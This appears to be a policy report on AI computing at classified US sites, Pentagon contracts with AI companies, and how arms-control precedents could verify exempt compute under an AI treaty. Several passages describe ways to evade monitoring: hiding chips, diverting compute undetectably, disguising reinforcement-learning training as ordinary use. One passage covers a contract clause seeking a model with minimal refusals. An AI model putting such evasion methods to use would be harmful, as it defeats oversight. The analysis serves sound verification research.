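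OpenAI's agreement requires its models to be deployed only in the cloud. OpenAI says this is partly to keep them off edge devices, which are computers close to where the work happens, such as one inside a drone. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is reasonable for a weapon that must work without a radio link, but a weapon with a good link could take instructions from a data center, so OpenAI also relies on the contract and its own staff.

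The other reason is that OpenAI can supervise the use of its models in a cloud. There it can run its "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses of a model. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Behind an air gap, the checking would depend on the cleared engineers and safety researchers whom the agreement also provides for. Even in a cloud, a classifier can check only what passes through the model. It can flag a request to track an American citizen, but it may not be able to detect what an officer later does with a harmless-looking summary.

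The clause on autonomous weapons is weaker than the red line it supports, because it forbids the model to direct such weapons on its own only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The ban might seem to lapse if the policy stopped requiring that control, but OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies as they stand today. The clearest support for this in the published passages is a reference to the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

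OpenAI added two more limits on 2 March. One explicitly bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The other is the department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. Two agencies could therefore use the same chips in the same region but have different rights to the models on them.

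These terms differ from OpenAI's earlier arrangement with Los Alamos, which put o3 on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer. If the cloud-only rule holds, an exemption for government-owned supercomputers would cover o3 on Venado but might not cover the military's main use of OpenAI's models. The Pentagon would then have a strong reason to ask the agreement's negotiators to exempt commercial clouds too.

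Google seems to have kept less control than OpenAI. Axios, citing a report by The Information, says Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its own. Knowing that a company supplies a model to a site is therefore little help in judging how closely it supervises the model's use there.

### What the released contracts add

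More than 400 pages of contract documents became public in September 2026 after The Intercept, a news outlet, sued for them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. The companies were to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis for the tools now on classified networks. Many pages are heavily redacted, and only OpenAI's contract reflects deployment on a classified network. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

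All four agreements provide for the company and the department to share information with each other. They also require the companies to forecast risks from their upcoming models so that the military can avoid "strategic surprise", according to an excerpt in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products, and would prefer independent assessments. Under this clause, the Pentagon may also learn about a frontier model's abilities before other governments do.

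The most disputed passage is a clause that sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in an updated contract, and a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted the update. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the final contract leaves it out.

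The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release is labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that hours later and said the department needed more time to investigate. OpenAI may well be right that it is a draft, since an early version could have been misfiled. If the clause is in the signed contract, the Pentagon could have a version of the model that behaves differently from the one OpenAI sells to the public, and safety tests of the public version would not reliably show how the Pentagon's version behaves.

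## How much AI computing does each hold, and what could it train?

El Capitan could train a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases in about two months, if Livermore used it for nothing else. Venado would need about three years. The government capacity that Amazon plans to build would need two or three days if all of it could work on one model, but an unknown share of it will be unclassified. Changing the assumptions behind these rough estimates can move them by a factor of two or more in either direction.

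### Why "exaflops" figures mislead

The exaflop measures speed but does not specify how precise the calculations are. A computer can store a number in 64 bits, which keeps about 16 significant digits, or in 16 or 8 bits, which keep between one and three. Machine learning works well at 32 bits or fewer, according to HPL-MxP, a benchmark for supercomputers. Training a neural network is already noisy, so a little rounding does not harm it. Physics simulations usually need 64 bits because each step starts from the result of the last, so rounding errors can build up over many steps.

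Numbers with fewer bits need simpler circuits and less memory traffic, so an H100 can do about 15 times as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 64.

The Chinese supercomputer LineShine led the TOP500, the best-known 64-bit ranking, in November with 2.198 exaflops, and El Capitan came second (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). LineShine has no GPUs, the chips that do most AI work (James, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, 2026), so its first place is poor evidence that it would beat El Capitan at AI.

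Venado's "10 exaflops", by contrast, overstates the computing it could usually bring to training large models. HPE, Nvidia and Los Alamos gave that figure in 2022 without stating the precision. Later reports put it at 8 bits, and the laboratory had not confirmed any speed when it unveiled the machine, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer*. Divided among 2,560 chips, the figure comes to 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each. That matches Nvidia's advertised 8-bit peak for a Hopper chip, which assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because the numbers are zero, a shortcut developers rarely use when training large models.

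Without skipping zeros in the calculations, Venado's peak is about 5 exaflops at 8 bits and 2.5 at 16 bits. BestHub's rough estimate for 64 bits is only about 0.17 exaflops. Measured the same way as Venado's 10-exaflop figure, at 8 bits with zeros skipped, El Capitan's peak would be more than 170 exaflops.

### Converting chips and power to one scale

The H100-equivalent avoids most of this confusion because it compares chips at the same precision. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16 bits. The Hopper GPU in a Grace Hopper superchip and AMD's MI300A have nearly the same peak. Each accelerator at Los Alamos and Livermore therefore counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, although the conversion ignores differences in memory, networking and software.

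That gives 2,560 for Venado. El Capitan started with 44,544 chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *El Capitan named world's most powerful supercomputer*. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *El Capitan* gives 45,056 as of November 2025, after Livermore added an 88th cabinet, though Lockwood inferred that cabinet's chip count from the others.

Amazon plans to add "nearly 1.3 gigawatts" of AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers but has not published a chip count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. At that rate, Amazon's planned capacity would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

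One kilowatt per chip is a reasonable middle value. El Capitan draws 34.8 megawatts at its peak, or 0.77 kilowatts per chip, while an H100 data center can need more than a kilowatt per chip once cooling and other equipment are included. Amazon had not yet broken ground when it announced the plan, so it will probably install newer chips that do more work per watt than the H100. The total could then exceed two million H100-equivalents. It could also fall well below 1.3 million if much of the power goes to ordinary processors for simulation.

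### How long training would take

The formula is:

Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down. The main estimates here assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. On those assumptions, Venado does 2,560 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, useful operations a second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take it about 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or a little over three years.

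The slow case in the table halves utilization to 20%, which immature software or frequent faults might cause. The fast case assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, as Scher and colleagues do, and makes every run 2.5 times as fast as in the main estimate.

| Site | H100-equivalents | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup>, slow case | 10<sup>26</sup>, fast case |
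|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | 11 days | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 15 months |
| El Capitan | 45,056 | 15 hours | 64 days | 128 days | 26 days |
| Amazon's whole plan | 1.3 million | 32 minutes | 2.2 days | 4.5 days | 21 hours |

Time is inversely proportional to each term below the line in the formula, so a site with half the chips takes twice as long.

The HPL-MxP benchmark provides a partial check on the El Capitan estimate. It solves a huge set of equations mostly in low precision, then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on it, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*, compared with 1.809 exaflops on the 64-bit test (HPE, 2025). At 16.7 exaflops, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 69 days. The check is only partial because solving equations is a different task from training and because scores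 depend on the precision used. According to Lockwood's page *HPL MxP*, going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the score, and the rules now require at least 16.

The Amazon row is much less realistic than the other two. Nobody could usefully spread a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations over 1.3 million chips for half an hour, since starting the job and moving the data would take longer than the arithmetic. Amazon also has six government regions, two each for Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud, and a single training run could not easily span the separate classification levels. If Amazon divided the new capacity equally, each region would get about 217,000 H100-equivalents and would take 13 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while other customers would want the same chips.

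### How much of Amazon's capacity is classified?

Amazon has not published how it will divide the 1.3 gigawatts between GovCloud, which is unclassified, and its classified regions, or how much classified capacity it already has. The number of government customers is a poor guide to the split. Most of the more than 11,000 agencies Amazon reports as customers presumably handle no classified information, but one intelligence agency could use more computing than thousands of small offices.

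Despite this gap, the planned classified cloud would probably be larger than any one weapons laboratory machine now running. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, Amazon would match El Capitan by devoting 45 megawatts, or about 3.5% of the plan, to classified regions. If a tenth of the plan were classified, that share would hold 130,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times as many as El Capitan, and could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 22 days. Today's classified cloud could be larger or smaller than El Capitan.

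The government laboratories' supercomputers are small compared with the whole industry's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of them. El Capitan's chips equal about 0.3% of the world total, and Amazon's planned capacity would equal about 8%.

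### Against treaty thresholds and real models

All three could quickly exceed the thresholds in the strictest proposals. Venado, the smallest, could reach the Scher draft's monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in under three hours and its ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> in 11 days. A site kept below 10<sup>24</sup> operations a year could hold only about 80 chips.

That ban's threshold is low compared with the computing used to train existing models. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Venado would need about 45 days to train a model of that size, and El Capitan less than three. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Venado would take nearly four months to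 reach that threshold, and El Capitan about six days.

Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer. This weakens the reassuring belief that frontier models need far more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

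backslashN calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be dangerous. Replying to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, and that the danger depends on how much computing the most worrying abilities need. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, due to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. El Capitan would need more than two and a half years for that, and Amazon's whole plan about a month. But Nesov also thinks that this year's improvements in method cut the computing needed for a given ability by about a factor of three, which matches the yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

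Even with enough chips, Livermore might not be able to train a Claude model. Anthropic's low figure reflects training methods and data that the laboratory presumably lacks, and it appears to exclude the experiments that preceded the training of the released models. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Livermore would also have to give up about a sixth of a year's weapons simulation. The risk to an agreement would be greater if a frontier company brought its methods to an exempt site, and classified cloud providers already have the commercial relationships for that.

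Counting only AI accelerators could also miss some capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten leave general-purpose processors out of their analysis. If LineShine could train a model at its TOP500 speed, which is a generous assumption, it would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about five days, sooner than Venado would.

### Running a model takes far less

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running it takes roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. The number of tokens makes a bigger difference, since training a frontier model involves tens of trillions of tokens and a long answer involves perhaps 10,000.

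Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models use about 450 billion parameters per token. A long answer from such a model would take about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be enough for 11 billion long answers. Utilization is usually lower when running a model than when training one, because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Even at 10% utilization, Venado could produce about 2.5 million long answers a day, which is plenty for the staff of three laboratories. It could instead run more than 5,000 AI agents around the clock, each writing 50 tokens a second.

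The minimum size of a site that can run a model depends on the memory the model needs. BestHub lists 96 gigabytes of memory for each of Venado's accelerators, so a model that fills a terabyte needs at least 11 of them, and 16 would leave some room for the conversations in progress. A site far too small to train a frontier model can therefore run one if somebody delivers the weights. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is also the largest that the Scher draft would leave unregistered.

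Further training of a finished model falls between these extremes. Adapting the same 450-billion-parameter model to 10 billion tokens of secret documents would take about 2.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or seven hours on Venado. Such training can considerably improve a model's abilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to Kaplan's data, such gains come from reinforcement learning. During that stage, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, so an inspector who saw only power use or network traffic could easily mistake the training for ordinary use of the model.

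## How have earlier arms-control treaties treated sites that stay secret?

Arms-control treaties have often let states keep a site secret in return for something the other parties could count, such as kilograms of uranium or missiles passing through a gate. Nuclear and chemical treaties contain exemptions that an AI agreement could copy. Two US efforts with Moscow developed ways to check a secret site or object from the outside. One ran for almost 13 years, and the other never came into use. These arrangements all covered physical things, which are harder to copy, replace and repurpose than computing.

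### Nuclear material that leaves safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most states from making nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their compliance by accounting for their nuclear material, a system known as safeguards. But the treaty allows some military uses of that material, such as fueling submarine reactors. The Vienna research center VCDNP (2023) describes how the committee that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, wrote paragraph 14 to deal with such uses.

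Under the text of the agreement published by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, a state that wants to withdraw material from safeguards has four duties:

- It must tell the IAEA about the activity and confirm that the material will not go into weapons or break an earlier promise of peaceful use.
- It must agree with the IAEA, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
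- It must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and of any exports.
- It must accept safeguards again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedure and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or learn classified details of it.

A similar rule for computing would let a state exempt chips from monitoring if it declared them and kept a running total. The state would report how many chips of each type had left monitoring, and for how long, but not what they were used for. The rule would suit a machine like Venado, which kept the same chips when it moved from open science to weapons work.

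Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. In March 2023 it asked for a paragraph 14 arrangement (IAEA, 2024), which no state had completed before. According to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, the arrangement was not yet finished in June 2026. The mission promised that the IAEA would still be able to confirm that nobody had diverted declared material.

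The partners also face a dispute over the role of the IAEA's Board of Governors. The agency's director general will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve it. In March the Australian Embassy rejected the suggestion that the Board would have no say. FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) shows that the subject was on the Board's agenda again in September. An AI agreement would need to settle in advance who accepts an exemption, or the parties could repeat this argument over each new site.

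Paragraph 14's approach would work less well for chips after they return from classified work. Inspectors can measure the uranium that returns from a submarine and check whether the missing amount matches what the reactor should have used. A chip looks the same whether it simulated warheads or trained a banned model, and the owner would keep any model it trained.

INFCIRC/153 also requires the IAEA to exempt small quantities at a state's request, up to one kilogram of "special fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A formula puts different materials on one scale, much as the H100-equivalent does for chips. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight times its enrichment, and uranium below 20% counts at its weight times five times the square of its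 enrichment. The limit therefore allows about 1.1 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment, or 20 kilograms at 10%.

If a state wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, the agreement provides for reapplying safeguards to the exempt material. An equivalent rule for computing would end the exemption of any chips added to a monitored cluster.

### The US national security exclusion

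The United States is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons, so it does not have to accept inspections. It still volunteered for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than ordinary safeguards do. According to BIS, a bureau of the US Commerce Department, the United States accepts every measure in the model protocol except where applying it would give inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to related places and information.

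The United States also keeps the right to decide when and where managed access applies, according to *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a summary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US research group. Managed access can protect business secrets as well as government secrets, which would matter to a cloud provider.

Congress tightened these rules when it put the Additional Protocol into US law. The U.S. Code (2006) forbids the government to give the IAEA information of direct national security significance about any site associated with the Defense or Energy Department, and it forbids anyone to show the agency Restricted Data. These sections cover only the Additional Protocol, so an AI agreement would need its own law, but Congress would probably want similar protection for the weapons laboratories and for NNSA's new cloud with Amazon.

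Other states could accept such a broad exclusion because they gave up little by doing so. The United States was already allowed to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors had no secret weapons program to catch. BIS says the United States joined to show other countries that safeguards would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. An AI cap would bind the United States itself, and the same exclusion would let it decide which of its data centers the cap covered. The exclusion is therefore better evidence of what Washington would ask for than of what other governments would accept.

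### One declared site for banned chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans nerve agents such as sarin and VX, but states need small amounts to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The treaty, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces, lets a state hold no more than one metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals at a time and requires most production to take place at a "single small-scale facility" (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*).

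The convention limits this facility's equipment as well as its output. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 liters, and the vessels larger than five liters may total no more than 500 liters. The production line may not be set up to run continuously. A state that ignored the output limit would still need a long time to make a militarily useful quantity, and would risk an inspection in the meantime.

The rules reproduced by FAS require a state to declare a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work and to give the same notice of planned changes. Within 90 days after the end of each year, the state must also report how much of each chemical the facility produced, acquired and consumed. Inspectors visit the site and can monitor it with instruments.

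The convention also allows a second facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others to make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare anything.

Of the precedents, the single small-scale facility is the closest to a capped exemption. The AI version would be a single national data center with a cap on its chips and perhaps on its yearly operations. The limit on equipment would be worth copying, because the number of chips is easier to check than the work they have done.

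The United States and Russia each declared tens of thousands of metric tons of chemical weapons, so a one-ton allowance gives a cheat very little. But an AI exemption that safe might be too small to be useful. If the Scher draft's ban threshold applied to a site's total computing for a year, the site could run only about 80 chips. An army also uses up its nerve agent, but it can run one finished model on every computer it owns.

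The convention also covers ordinary chemical companies, because many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. Companies above certain thresholds must declare their plants and accept inspections. A guide from India's CWC National Authority tells the government's escort officers to protect the plant's confidential information during an inspection and to clear up any doubts. Companies have operated under this system since 1997, which suggests that cloud providers could tolerate routine inspections if their competitors faced the same ones. Inspectors at a chemical plant can test samples for banned substances, but a data center has nothing comparable to sample.

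### Inspectors at the gates of two missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It also let each side watch the gates of one plant on the other's territory for up to 13 years (NTI, *INF Treaty Text*, 1987). American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, and Soviet inspectors went to a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private Hercules Corporation.

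American inspectors monitored the Votkinsk plant because it still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history, the SS-25's first stage was similar to that of the banned SS-20, and the two missiles traveled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage inside the canister, which was 2.87 meters for the SS-20 and 3.07 meters for the SS-25. The inspectors had to detect this 20-centimeter difference without entering the plant.

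Up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant, watched its exits day and night, and patrolled the perimeter. Under the inspection protocol published by FAS, large shipments had to leave through a single gate, and the plant could have no more than two other exits, both with sensors. The Soviets had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile. The inspectors could weigh and measure it, X-ray the canister, and have a canister opened eight times a year. They had to let smaller vehicles go without further inspection.

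The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute. It was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after inspections began, and Soviet officials then objected to its data storage and radiation safety. According to the history published by FAS, they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar on 1 March, and it sat under American observation for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister for inspection, moved the railcar out, and sent two more missiles through unscanned. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month.

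Parties to an AI agreement should expect similar arguments over any device that a foreign government installs at a secret site. The Votkinsk dispute ended well because both governments wanted the treaty to work and because the inspectors had other ways to check missiles, such as measuring them by hand, while the diplomats argued about the scanner.

Magna is the better precedent for a company's data center. The plant had stopped making motors for the American Pershing II, another banned missile, but it still made other rocket motors. A US official and the company built a fence two miles long and nine feet high around 185 acres, and the staff received training on the treaty and security. According to the history published by FAS, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The head of the US inspection agency praised the company's cooperation after what he called a difficult start.

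At first the Soviet inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether large cargo exceeded 3.68 meters in length and 1.02 meters in diameter, the size of a Pershing II's first stage. The plant kept producing throughout. Monitoring at both plants under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, a US defense agency. By then, a private company's site had hosted foreign inspectors for almost 13 years.

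The Hercules plant at Magna was chosen for reciprocity, not because Moscow particularly suspected it. FAS's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes it as the only US defense plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously. Magna therefore shows that continuous inspection can work at one plant, but it is weaker evidence of what covering dozens of data centers would cost.

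The treaty also did not let inspectors visit other missile factories or the sites from which each side launched research rockets. Under the research exemption, each side could have no more than 35 launchers for these rockets, all of them fixed, above ground and at listed sites, and had to give ten days' notice of a launch. The exemption was tolerable without inspectors because satellites could count the launchers, but satellites cannot count chips inside a building.

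Gate inspections would also have to change for data centers. INF inspectors looked for large objects leaving a site, while AI inspectors would mostly look for chips entering one. A rule that let small vehicles pass uninspected would be useless, because one van can carry hundreds of chips. Someone could also carry a model's weights out on a drive in their pocket, or send them over an outside network connection if the site has one.

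### Confirming one fact about a secret object

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for it, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that its aim was to let the two countries place classified forms of weapons material under IAEA monitoring, permanently and irreversibly. Ordinary safeguards were unsuitable because they depend on precise measurements, which can reveal the design of a warhead component.

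The experts' solution was to measure the secret object but show the inspectors only the answer to an agreed question. It would work roughly like this:

1. The host places a sealed container of plutonium inside the measuring equipment.
2. Detectors record the neutrons and gamma rays that the plutonium gives off.
3. A computer behind an "information barrier" compares the readings with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass and a composition typical of weapons.
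4. The inspectors see a pass or a fail for each threshold, and none of the readings.

The host had to be sure that the inspection equipment leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to show a pass every time. An instrument is usually tested by measuring a known object, but here that object had to be unclassified and might be quite unlike the classified one being inspected.

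The initiative ended in 2002 without inspecting any weapons material, apparently more because of politics than the remaining technical problems. After elections in both countries, the new governments chose, in Shea's words, to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. A model agreement also survives, and Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that it could still be the basis for real agreements.

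The same approach could show, for example, whether a secret site holds more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. But plutonium gives off radiation that its owner can't reprogram, whereas a chip's report about itself depends on hardware and software that the owner might have altered. Tests for chips might also have to be developed faster. The experts spent six years on plutonium, whose physics never changes, while chipmakers release new AI chips every year or two, and each might need a new test.

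*Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea 2001) also describes a simpler option, processing the material until it no longer holds secrets and then inspecting it. The order could be reversed for chips. A new chip contains no secrets, so inspectors could examine and record it before it enters a classified building.

### Why computing is harder to account for

Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting for material. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to state how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, and a state that diverts plutonium has less of it left to show. Diverting computing uses up time but no chips, so counting chips would not reveal it. If El Capitan spent June on a forbidden training run, an inspector would count the same number of chips on 31 May and 1 July.

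Switching a plant to another product is also slow and often visible. The Votkinsk plant would have needed different parts and tooling to go back to building SS-20s. But a supercomputer's operator can stop a physics simulation and start training a model within minutes, and that change is hard to see from outside. Replacing old chips with faster ones is nearly as hard to see.

Nuclear work tends to leave traces as well. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in environmental samples from a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had renovated the building. The United States takes such sampling seriously enough that a section of the U.S. Code, *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling*, bars it at particular US locations unless certain conditions are met. An AI training run leaves logs and files, but the operator can delete them.

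In one respect, chips are easier to track than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, and safeguards under INFCIRC/153 begin only after mining and ore processing. Advanced AI chips come from a few factories, so an agreement could start counting them there, before any reached a secret site.

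## Which is easier to fence off from monitored computing?

Counting chips as they leave the factory helps an AI agreement only if the parties know which side of the fence each chip ends up on. The fence has to hold at four boundaries:

- Building: exempt and monitored machines stand in separate places, so an inspector can visit one without seeing the other.
- Chip stock: chips that someone bought for one side stay there.
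- Network: data, model weights and jobs don't pass between the sides unnoticed.
- Legal ownership: different organizations control the two sides, so nobody can move things across by an internal decision.

### One machine, bought once

A weapons laboratory does best at keeping its chip stock separate, because a supercomputer's chips are mostly installed and removed together. El Capitan has 88 cabinets of 512 chips each. A cabinet weighs about 9,000 pounds, according to ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer*, and Livermore apparently had to reinforce the floor. A cheat could remove single circuit boards more easily than a cabinet, but this would leave gaps in a machine that works as one unit.

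Chips from a classified machine are also unlikely to return to ordinary use. Livermore shut down Sierra in October 2025, after about seven years of classified simulations, and then dismantled it, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*. Inspectors would have had to watch one long delivery and one dismantling, with little hardware moving in or out between them.

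El Capitan moved to classified use in a single, documented step. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) required formal certification that the machine was ready for the classified environment, including tests of its hardware and software. After six months of final preparation, El Capitan began classified production work in September 2025, according to the laboratory's annual report (LLNL).

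Ownership is nearly as simple. The laboratory's contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, buys equipment under its contract with NNSA, according to LLNL's *Request for Information No. HPC-007* (2025). The contractor has no public cloud that could use the same chips.

"Bought once" is a slight exaggeration, because El Capitan's 88th cabinet was a late addition. That cabinet's 512 chips alone are 32 times the Scher draft's registration threshold. The Lynx cluster was another addition (Nextgov/FCW). Inspectors could still track a few additions like these without much trouble.

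The building is a harder boundary to maintain. El Capitan shares a hall with Tuolumne, an unclassified machine of the same design, and LLNL lists a third, RZAdams. If El Capitan were exempt and Tuolumne monitored, an inspector counting Tuolumne's chips would be a few steps from a weapons computer with identical parts.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the owner of a declared data center could hide chips in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none, or move them during an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking buildings for hidden rooms and using cameras to show that nobody diverts chips. An exempt hall next door would defeat both checks because inspectors could not enter it. Fencing off the whole computing center would avoid this problem, but it would also exempt Tuolumne, and the fence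 would have to enclose three buildings, according to LLNL's *Applying and Supporting State-of-the-Art Computing*.

### Two rules that a weapons laboratory breaks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes two rules about what may share a site with an AI data center. Aaron Scher is also the lead author of the draft treaty.

An agreement could require AI data centers to be kept separate from other computing. Inspectors could then apply security, verification and enforcement measures without disturbing unrelated work. They could also learn more from a site's total power draw, because no other power-hungry work would be adding to it.

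The other rule would keep AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities. Inspecting a site or tracking its chips is much harder when doing so might reveal military secrets.

Scher and Thiergart rate both rules as highly feasible within one or two years, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of their estimates.

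Livermore breaks the rule on mixed computing, and moving El Capitan to a separate building wouldn't fix that. The machine runs AI and weapons simulations on the same chips, so its power draw would still combine the two. The mixing will probably increase. Livermore's *RFI Technical Considerations* (2025), a planning document for computer suppliers, predicts that simulations will generate the training data for the vast majority of the laboratory's AI uses, with training running alongside them.

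A weapons laboratory cannot meet the military rule, since designing warheads is its main job. NNSA is also planning an AI data center at Savannah River, another site in its weapons complex, and has selected Amentum as a contractor for the project (NNSA).

However, these rules are for data centers that inspectors would monitor. If a state also applied the military rule in reverse, keeping all its exempt computing inside military sites and all its monitored computing outside them, the laboratory's existing perimeter could separate the two. The drawback is that everything inside would be exempt, including open research that doesn't need secrecy. The rule on mixed computing would still matter for a capped exemption if inspectors relied on power readings to check the cap.

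### Separate buildings, same supplier

A classified cloud region is already largely fenced off, since Amazon keeps it separate from the public cloud. The buildings presumably contain little besides data center equipment, so an inspector at the perimeter wouldn't be next to a warhead design office. The hardware is also fairly standard, which makes it easier to count.

A classified cloud region does better than Livermore on the separation rules, but it doesn't fully meet them. It is usually on private land, outside any military base, though its data can be just as secret. It also mixes AI chips with storage and ordinary processors. Amazon could fix that by giving the AI chips their own buildings and power meters, whereas Livermore can't separate two kinds of work that run on the same chip.

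A classified cloud region's weakest boundary is the one around its chip stock, because the cloud company adds capacity whenever demand requires it. If Amazon installed its planned 1.3 million H100-equivalents evenly over five years and put a tenth of them in classified regions, about 500 would enter those regions every week, roughly the equivalent of one El Capitan cabinet. Amazon has published no such schedule, but the example shows how much more often chips would enter classified cloud regions than a laboratory.

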